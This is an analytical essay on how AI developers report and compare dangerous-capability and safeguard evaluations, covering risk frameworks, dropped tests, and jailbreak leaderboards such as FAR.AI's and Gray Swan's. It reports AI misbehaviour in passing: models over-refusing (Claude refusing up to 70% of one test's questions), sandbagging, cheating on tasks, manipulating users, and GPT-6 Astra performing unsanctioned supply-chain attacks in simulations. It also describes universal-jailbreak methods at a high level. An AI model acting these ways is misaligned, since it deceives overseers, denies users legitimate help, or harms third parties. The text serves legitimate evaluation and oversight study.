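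By 2026, it had become more common to report both what a model could do if misused and how well its safeguards hold up. Google's Argon report has separate sections for the two, and its coverage of safeguards includes their resistance to attack. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hazardous biology queries. Switching off such filters does not remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. That tendency alone can lower a score by 15 points, as the two versions of Astra show, so reports also need to explain what "safeguards off" means.

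### What appears beside the score

Most readers cannot interpret a score on a virology test without something to compare it with. In its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of other Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six results and plausibly matched them on the other three. The results are much more alarming with that comparison, even though Google had not changed or hidden any of the model's scores.

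The improved comparison is also flawed, because the human scores for the virology test came from the harder version, in which experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini took the single-answer version. This makes the model look better against the experts than it should. Reed and colleagues point out the mismatch, and it also shows why a developer might hesitate to add a human baseline that someone else collected.

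Human baselines now provide less reassurance. SecureBio found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on its fixed question sets. GPT-5.6 Sol then did well on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks and set new records on several. Once a model has passed the experts, comparing it with other current models reveals more.

Google often compares a new model with one of its older ones. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports everyday safety results as changes from an earlier Gemini model, such as −0.33% for text safety. Readers can tell from this that little changed, but not how often either model broke the rules or how Gemini ranks against Claude.

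Mowshowitz's more serious charge about the Argon report is that Google switched between comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon would always win. He thinks the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whatever the facts. Google did use both models. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Argon is better than 3.1 Pro at avoiding forbidden content, and Google separately described Argon as far better than 3.8 Flash on a group of tests.

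Google may also have had an innocent reason for switching between comparison models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for 3.1 Pro to February 2026 and the one for 3.8 Flash to September, and it lists no newer Pro model before Argon. Google therefore had two plausible predecessors, an older model from the stronger line and a recent one from the cheaper line. Some tests may not have existed when it evaluated the older model. Mowshowitz charges that Google chose between the two based on their results, which could be tested by comparing both models' scores with Argon's on every measure he disputes. Without those scores, the switching is suspicious but its purpose remains uncertain.

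Sycophancy is also a behaviour score, so every developer wants to look good on it, whoever is reading. With hazard scores, the flattering comparison depends on the audience. A developer can compare its new model with a weaker predecessor to make the advance look large to customers, or with an equally capable rival to make the added danger look small to regulators. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores on ordinary benchmarks, and they warned in 2025 that similar practices might spread to safety.

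Some comparisons are unfair by accident. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio ran. On 30 October 2026 it corrected the score to 59.2%, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not. The mistake had made Astra look more capable, and therefore more hazardous, than a fair comparison would have. The 2.4-point correction is larger than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic when OpenAI claimed the lead on CyberGym in June.

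### Publishing late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at an international summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release, although testing alone would not fulfil that promise. The card appeared weeks after the model, and Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted a governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". By the end of June, Google had published a fuller report, which Reed and colleagues later chose as one of the three most informative.

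Google published its biology scores within months, which suggests it wasn't simply trying to hide them. But customers had already adopted the model by then, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release it or first impressions of it.

Whether a developer publishes a model card can also depend on how it labels the release. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released that model only as an experiment, though people could still use it. A developer that calls an early release experimental can gain users and publicity before it has to give a full account of the risks.

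Other developers disclosed far less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the reports on seven companies' models. Anthropic had published more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with scores for humans and other models, while DeepSeek had published none for R1. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta said it had evaluated Llama 3.1 and had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but it gave no scores that anyone could check.

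A ranking built from these reports would mostly have measured how much each developer disclosed. The Future of Life Institute could list 16 pages of evidence about what Claude Opus 4 might do if misused and nothing comparable for R1, although R1's weights were free to download and nobody could withdraw them. If the ranking had left out models without scores, developers that published none would have escaped notice, and those that disclosed the most would have supplied most of the alarming scores. A developer that publishes its results can therefore reasonably object to being ranked on what it chose to disclose.

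### Tests and categories that disappeared

Developers also stop reporting results they used to publish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In February 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Medium in that category, one level below High. That April it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules on how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

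McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category", which no longer covered persuasion once OpenAI removed it from those categories. OpenAI assigned levels for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion, in the card for GPT-5.6, the August update to that model, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's explanation gives a reason to manage the risk elsewhere, but not a reason to stop publishing a score.

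Google has kept the category under the name "harmful manipulation". Its Argon report devotes 15 pages to it, compared with 12 to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and seven to cybersecurity. This suggests that a developer can still test for manipulation and report on it at length, so OpenAI could probably have continued to do so. Page counts don't show which risk is greater. Nobody can currently compare the two companies' models on this hazard from their own reports.

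The timing of persuasion's removal looks suspicious because its last rating was one step from a level that would have restricted release. But if OpenAI removed the category to avoid a bad rating, it did not do the same elsewhere. It kept the categories in which its models were improving fastest, and has since declared that they crossed serious thresholds in all three. In November, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in self-improvement when it could have dodged the question.

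OpenAI gave good reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which developers had long competed for first place. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty checks make scores too low and prior exposure makes them too high, so a small lead on the benchmark was no longer strong evidence that one model was better than another.

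Other companies could examine this reasoning and dispute it, whatever OpenAI stood to gain from changing the test. But SWE-bench Verified is an ordinary coding benchmark, and no safety decision depended on its scores. The persuasion category did have consequences for release, and OpenAI published nothing comparable when it removed that category.

| What changed | Earlier result | Stated reason | Replacement | Near a safety threshold? |
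|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed persuasion as a tracked category, April 2025 | Medium (GPT-4.5) | Other policies would handle the risk | Usage rules and investigations, with no regular score | Yes, one level below High |
| OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | About 80% for leading models | Faulty checks and exposure in training, with a published audit | Other coding benchmarks | No threshold attached |
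| OpenAI replaced multiple-choice ProtocolQA in its o3 report, April 2025 | 75% (o1-preview) | Open-ended questions are harder and more realistic | Open-ended ProtocolQA | Close to the human expert score of about 79% |

These individual cases cannot show how often developers drop tests, or whether they do so more often when a result is close to a threshold. Answering that would require counting every test in each developer's successive cards, which is difficult because developers also reorganise their reports. In the Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic labelled some of its biology exercises by the level of protection they might trigger. By June 2026 it was sorting its biology tests by whether they concerned known or new weapons. A test that disappears in such a reorganisation may have been dropped, moved to another heading or renamed.

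Saturation is a credible reason for many of the changes in biology tests. Epoch AI found that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological risk in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time, but SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that it too has become easy by human standards. In 2025, fixed question sets supplied much of Google's published evidence. Google now puts them in a section of about a page in the Argon report, headed "Additional static evaluations", after its main assessment of biological and chemical capability.

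Saturation, when models score near a test's maximum, is a better reason to replace the test in a ranking than to leave its result out of a safety report. The score still shows that the model has the ability, and reporting it takes only one line. Test makers can also keep using the old questions as a check on the new ones, because a model that suddenly fails questions its predecessors answered easily may be refusing to answer or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

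## How different risk scales make similar results look different

In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview through the same hacking tests and found them about equally capable. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic gave almost no one access to Mythos Preview. Those decisions alone would suggest that Mythos Preview was far more dangerous. The companies' official risk labels don't help much in comparing the models either, because each company wrote its own scale.

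### Two similar results and two decisions

AISI's suite includes 95 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives success rates on the hardest tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. These rates, and those of two weaker models, are consistent with 105 attempts per model, possibly 21 tasks tried five times each. If each model made 105 attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times.

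AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts without a password and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Each model averaged about 22 steps. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so neither result shows what would happen against a well-defended company.

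In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed three. Mythos Preview's six came from a newer checkpoint, so they don't correct its earlier three. The institute didn't explain why GPT-5.5 completed one more than before. Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks also changed, from the 73% the institute reported in April to a later 68.6%, which The Decoder does not explain. These shifts are as large as the original gaps between the two models.

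Six successes against three is still weak evidence on its own. If the models were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint had both failed it. So Mythos Preview was probably ahead by mid-May, although the versions AISI tested first were about level.

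Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos because the model's safeguards were not ready and defenders needed a head start. The press sometimes shortened this explanation. For example, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the company claimed the model was too powerful for general release, which leaves out the safeguards.

OpenAI's rules let it release a model rated High in cybersecurity once suitable safeguards are in place. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put the company's previous models at that level, presumably including GPT-5.5. On this account, the two companies differed mainly over whether their safeguards were ready.

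AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in six hours its researchers developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution was unnecessary, or that the real reason for it was a shortage of computing power. The same results could also mean that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before its safeguards were good enough.

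### What moves a model up each scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

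In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

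OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a certain level. OpenAI can then have experts attack the model or run laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, under the oversight of a board committee, so a score above the indicative threshold does not settle the rating. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in its operational work, so a model below High now has no level.

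Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise the team would otherwise need. The policy also covers automated research and AI systems in a position to commit sabotage.

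Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, and the change log lists no removal of one since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have had no formal level for cybersecurity risk when it withheld Mythos Preview because of that risk, while OpenAI had one and sold GPT-5.5.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff write an assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Until the February rewrite, the company linked capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which listed the protections each threshold required. It stopped defining future levels because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it still uses ASL-3 as a name for protections it has in place, including classifiers that block weapons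 requests and measures against theft of the model. ASL-3 is therefore not equivalent to High, which describes an ability.

Anthropic also changes its definitions between models. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons, saying the change would better track the threat it was worried about. Two weeks later it launched Mythos 5, which it judged had not crossed the revised threshold, though less clearly than earlier models. It is unclear from the change log whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. The timing looks convenient for Anthropic, but a developer is also most likely to notice faults in a definition when a model comes close to meeting it.

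Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route without added protections. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn the company before its next full assessment that a model may reach the critical level. An alert can draw on test results and expert opinion. Google then assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and may add protections. If it concludes the risk is acceptable and the model remains far from the critical level, it may instead raise the alert threshold. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for some hazards, but not for cybersecurity.

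Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates models as critical, high, or moderate or lower, based on how much a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Meta has no fixed set of tests. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating, usually after tests on a version of the model without safeguards. The previous framework, as METR quotes it, said "uniquely enable". A model no more capable than its rivals would hardly have met that description, so the newer wording makes a high rating easier to reach.

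xAI relies more on numbers. Its framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and METR found in December 2025 that it put unusual weight on quantitative benchmarks. An outsider could check a numerical limit more easily than a phrase like "substantially contribute". But METR did not count xAI among the seven companies whose policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and weak elicitation can keep a model below any numerical limit.

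### One result on five scales

Suppose a model completes The Last Ones without help in three of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview first did.

| Developer | What the scale measures in cybersecurity | Where the result would fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Evidence for High, but the network was undefended |
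| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nowhere |
| Google DeepMind | A critical level with an alert threshold below it | Could contribute to an alert |
| Meta | Contribution to a catastrophic attack | Depends on the scenario |
| xAI | Quantitative thresholds for malicious use | No direct conversion from another test |

The translation fails first because the test's target, a simulated network without defenders, is not "reasonably hardened". OpenAI would need other evidence, such as exploits for real browsers, to rate the model High. The translation also fails because none of the definitions for OpenAI, Google or Meta sets a required success rate. Three completions in ten would be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

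Biology ratings are easier to compare. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High both concern models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. But companies can still use the same label for different levels of risk. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft rates a model critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known weapon. That ability would fit OpenAI's description of High, while its Critical rating would require help with a new threat or a model that could complete the whole process by itself.

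The scales also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model's rating against a fixed baseline stays the same when rivals catch up. But if the baseline is whatever is available now, as it seems to have been under Meta's "uniquely enable" wording, the rating can fall even though the model's abilities haven't changed.

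### "Cannot rule out" and similar phrases

On 7 August 2026, after several days of testing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. By November, the company was saying outright that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol met it.

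The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and covers a wide range of probabilities, so a developer with poor tests could honestly use it about a fairly weak model. A developer that thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold can truthfully say that it cannot rule this out, that it has no definitive evidence of it, or that it probably has not happened. A buyer will hear the first statement as a boast that the model is close to a new class of capability, and a regulator would be wise to plan for the worst, but neither learns how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

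The choice of words can also affect the developer's obligations. OpenAI's framework calls for it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. A firm Critical rating might have required it to stop more of that work. Still, OpenAI announced its uncertainty the day after reaching its conclusion, when it could have kept quiet and run more tests, which suggests that it wasn't mainly trying to avoid an alarming label.

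When OpenAI treats a model as High only as a precaution, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator will probably think this prudent. A buyer might take it as a sign that the model is exceptionally strong, or only that it has extra filters. The precautionary label also makes the developer's promises harder to enforce. In the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour, both sides had support in the text of OpenAI's framework. The framework lists those safeguards among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a High model, but the risk description beside that list links them to models that can also work independently for long periods.

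Developers also reassure readers by comparing a model with others already in use. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* compares the model with Meta's thresholds and with "model families of comparable capabilities", and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* repeats the wording. A regulator may conclude from this comparison that the release adds little danger, while a buyer learns that the model is competitive, though not that it is the best.

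Meta's framework has a legitimate purpose for comparing a new model with similar ones. Before testing, staff choose a "reference class" of similar models, then track the new model against it and publish results for both. But Meta picks the class itself, and small increases between "comparable" models can add up over several releases. If "comparable" means within five points, a developer could raise its score by four points in each of ten releases, from 40 to 80, and truthfully call every model comparable to the one before.

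A broad rating can hide an increase in ability in the same way. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a version of Muse Spark that reasons more deeply and coordinates several agents, and says it "retains the same risk thresholds" as the original. Buyers hear about the extra reasoning while regulators hear that the rating hasn't changed, and both statements can be true because one rating covers many levels of ability.

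### When a rival's model weakens the rules

A developer's framework can sometimes give it a reason to want a comparison. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

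Google is less specific. When it decides whether the risk of misuse from a public release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Under its framework, for example, the added risk from Google's own model would be "likely low" if similarly capable models with few protections were available. That passage of the framework doesn't commit Google to announcing when it has relied on this argument.

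Anthropic goes furthest in making its conduct depend on how it compares with its competitors. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a model that can automate AI research to a very high standard and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures and to delay until it does.

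An independent ranking could therefore help a developer in second place by providing evidence that a rival's model was at least as capable. The leader would welcome it much less. Anthropic's promise to wait could bind it if it clearly ranked first in automated research, but not if it tied with a rival. To make such an argument about cyberattacks, a company would need evidence like AISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also pointed to rivals' abilities when it defended Fable 5 in June. Neither case shows a developer using one of these clauses to relax its protections.

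The argument for the clauses is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Anthropic says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. But several companies can each make this argument about the others. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 10% with either of two models, and 11% with both. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only one percentage point, even though withdrawing both would lower it by nine.

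Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. These rules make the argument more visible, but two companies could still each use the other's models to justify proceeding.

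### Innocent explanations and a counterexample

Companies could have ended up with incompatible scales without trying to prevent comparison. They wrote their frameworks at different times, mainly to guide their own decisions, though they did read one another's work. OpenAI says that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing hazards. But borrowing procedures is easier than agreeing on a threshold, because a company that moves a threshold may have to reassess its existing models and protections.

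Developers also worry about different things. Meta sometimes publishes a model's weights, after which users can remove its safeguards, so it has reason to think about capabilities differently from a company that keeps control of its models. The evidence is also often too uncertain for exact limits, and Google says its assessments will often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether every frontier developer's safety case is good enough, which suggests that its main aim is not to avoid being judged on a common standard.

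In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its High level for AI self-improvement, a rating it did not have to defend against any outside test. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released publicly to reach that level, and GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. A model is rated High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The evidence included tests of whether the model could find out why OpenAI's own experiments had failed and shorten the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz thought the tests were not enough by themselves but were enough when combined with the staff's experience of using the model.

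The admission probably did OpenAI little harm. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only stronger security controls, and Astra already needed strict protections because it was rated Critical in cybersecurity. The rating may even have impressed some customers. But OpenAI could have avoided the headline by stressing how hard it is to measure a researcher's productivity, so the admission is evidence that developers don't always choose the least alarming label.

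A model of similar strength might get no such label at Anthropic. To meet the company's threshold for automated research, a model must be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must double, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. In 2025 it had a lower threshold for automating entry-level research, and it says in its current policy that adding an earlier threshold again may be sensible.

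Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 score about equally on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The index doesn't measure AI research specifically, so Astra may be better at it. But a ranking by each company's own labels could make OpenAI's model look more hazardous only because OpenAI's scale has a lower level to report than Anthropic's.

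## Which rankings developers accept and which they dispute

Although developers use incompatible risk scales, outsiders can compare their models by running the same tests on all of them. Several did so in 2026, but they mostly ranked the models on safeguards and behaviour rather than on the ability to cause harm. Developers' reactions are therefore better evidence of how they respond to a poor safeguard score than of how they would respond if their model were ranked the most capable of causing harm.

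### FAR.AI's test of safeguards

The hundredfold gap in the cost of breaking models' safeguards comes from a leaderboard that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched in July 2026. FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks built from widely known ways of getting past safeguards (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It made 1,000 of the attacks by combining these techniques at random, and an experienced tester made the other 500. It tried every attack on every model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

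The researchers began with only eight harmful requests in each domain to save money. If an attack worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
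|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks unlocked at least one domain in Grok 4.5. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit because the researchers found nothing they could price.

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, judged the responses. When people labelled 600 of them, they agreed with the graders on 89%. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held for every attack, one that truly worked 98% of the time would score only

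0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 75%,

so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The check says less about the other two models, because the earlier Claude and GPT models in the sample rarely gave in and left the graders few successes to miss. But a grader that misses a quarter of successes doesn't turn hundreds of jailbreaks into none.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is secure either. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still reaches about 0.4%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had found one before OpenAI updated the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified severe cyber jailbreak.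 FAR.AI's and AISI's results could both be right, or FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks could be much less effective at finding jailbreaks than a patient expert.

Another ranking has the same top and bottom. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from the security vendor F5, placed Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last. Fable 5 also came first for capability, so a developer can lead on both. But places change quickly, and a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 third.

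### What the ranked companies said

A reporter asked all four companies about FAR.AI's results. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson for Anthropic, said the results reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said nobody should read them as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the merged company that now makes Grok, did not respond.

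Google DeepMind's objection is fair, because FAR.AI measured how often safeguards failed, not how much a real attacker would have gained from the answers. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also warns that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. The same limits apply to Anthropic's result, but Aciman's published comment didn't mention them. Most companies would bring up the limits of any ranking only when they did badly on it, so this is weak evidence of a special dislike of safety rankings. SpaceXAI's silence is weak evidence too, since OpenAI also said nothing despite a perfect result.

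### Gray Swan's tracker and its customers

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Despite the name, the published results mostly concern safeguards and behaviour, such as cheating on tasks and manipulating users. The safeguard tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and chemical and biological misuse, where iAfrica reports that protections weakened under sustained pressure. Other benchmarks measure wasted tokens or ideological bias, which have little to do with catastrophic harm. The tracker also covers cybersecurity, where a benchmark could measure either attacking skill or resistance to misuse.

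Google's results show how much a developer's rank depends on the test. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the models that cheated most, but Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating. Nearly every large developer has a good result to advertise, which should help the "race to the top" on safety that Gray Swan's Zico Kolter says he wants.

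Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also works for the companies it ranks. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards that name it as an evaluator, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2026, PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* still described Kolter as an OpenAI board member, so readers may question OpenAI's first place for honesty. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's model 94.3% of the time. That result is evidence against simple favouritism, but the conflict of interest remains.

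Neither iAfrica's nor Fakti.bg's account of the launch includes a response from a ranked developer. Gray Swan's sales material may be more informative. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers scores that compare their models with their peers'. If developers buy these scores, they want to know how they rank but might resist other people knowing.

### Comparisons that developers agreed to

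In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes findings that embarrassed both companies. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models but got GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to help with simulated terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that certain jailbreaks worked more often on Claude models than on its own, and that Claude models avoided false statements partly by refusing up to 70% of the questions in one test.

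Anthropic volunteered that its setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools, so at least one developer has raised a technical objection that helped its rival. But the two companies had agreed to the exercise and ran the tests themselves. They compared behaviour and safeguards, and neither published a ranking of how much harm the models could do.

Developers have also cooperated with people who grade their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) says that xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai shared more information than they had for the previous edition. The July 2026 edition credits OpenAI with strong external testing but urges it to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. A company can improve its place in that index by answering questions and publishing policies, whereas it can move up a ranking of dangerous capabilities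 only by making its model more dangerous. It can also make the model appear less dangerous by hiding what it can do.

### Hidden names and permission to test

AISI used to hide the names of the models it tested. Its *Advanced AI evaluations May update*, from 2024, calls five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use, so AISI could test them without early access, but it needed the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that AISI could gain access to models only if companies agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. That dependence gave AISI a reason not to embarrass developers. But the code names don't prove that anyone asked for them, and AISI may have thought its methods were too new to support a public ranking.

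By 2026, AISI was publishing hacking results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, so they could be compared. In September, it named OpenAI's model in a headline: "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". It added that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

An evaluator can also soften a comparison with broad grades. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses five grade bands in its jailbreak benchmark. Two models in the same band get the same grade, so neither developer has to explain why its model came second. MLCommons also reports a "resilience gap", the fall in a model's rate of safe answers when somebody attacks it. A much less safe model can have a smaller gap. One that drops from 60% to 55% has a gap of five points, while one that drops from 99% to 90% has a gap of nine. MLCommons therefore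 starts from a grade for ordinary use.

FAR.AI's policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, describes which limits on publishing the organization will accept. FAR.AI caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of its revenue and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may sign confidentiality agreements covering unreleased models, so it often can't discuss its results on them, but it won't sign anything that stops it from commenting freely on public models. It may delay publication to prevent clear safety harms, but not to protect a company from competitive harm.

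Hazard rankings depend on developers' permission far more than safeguard rankings do. An evaluator can test safeguards on the public product, because the product includes them. A fair test of what the model could do without them usually needs a special version that only the developer can supply. For their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other temporary access with relaxed filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

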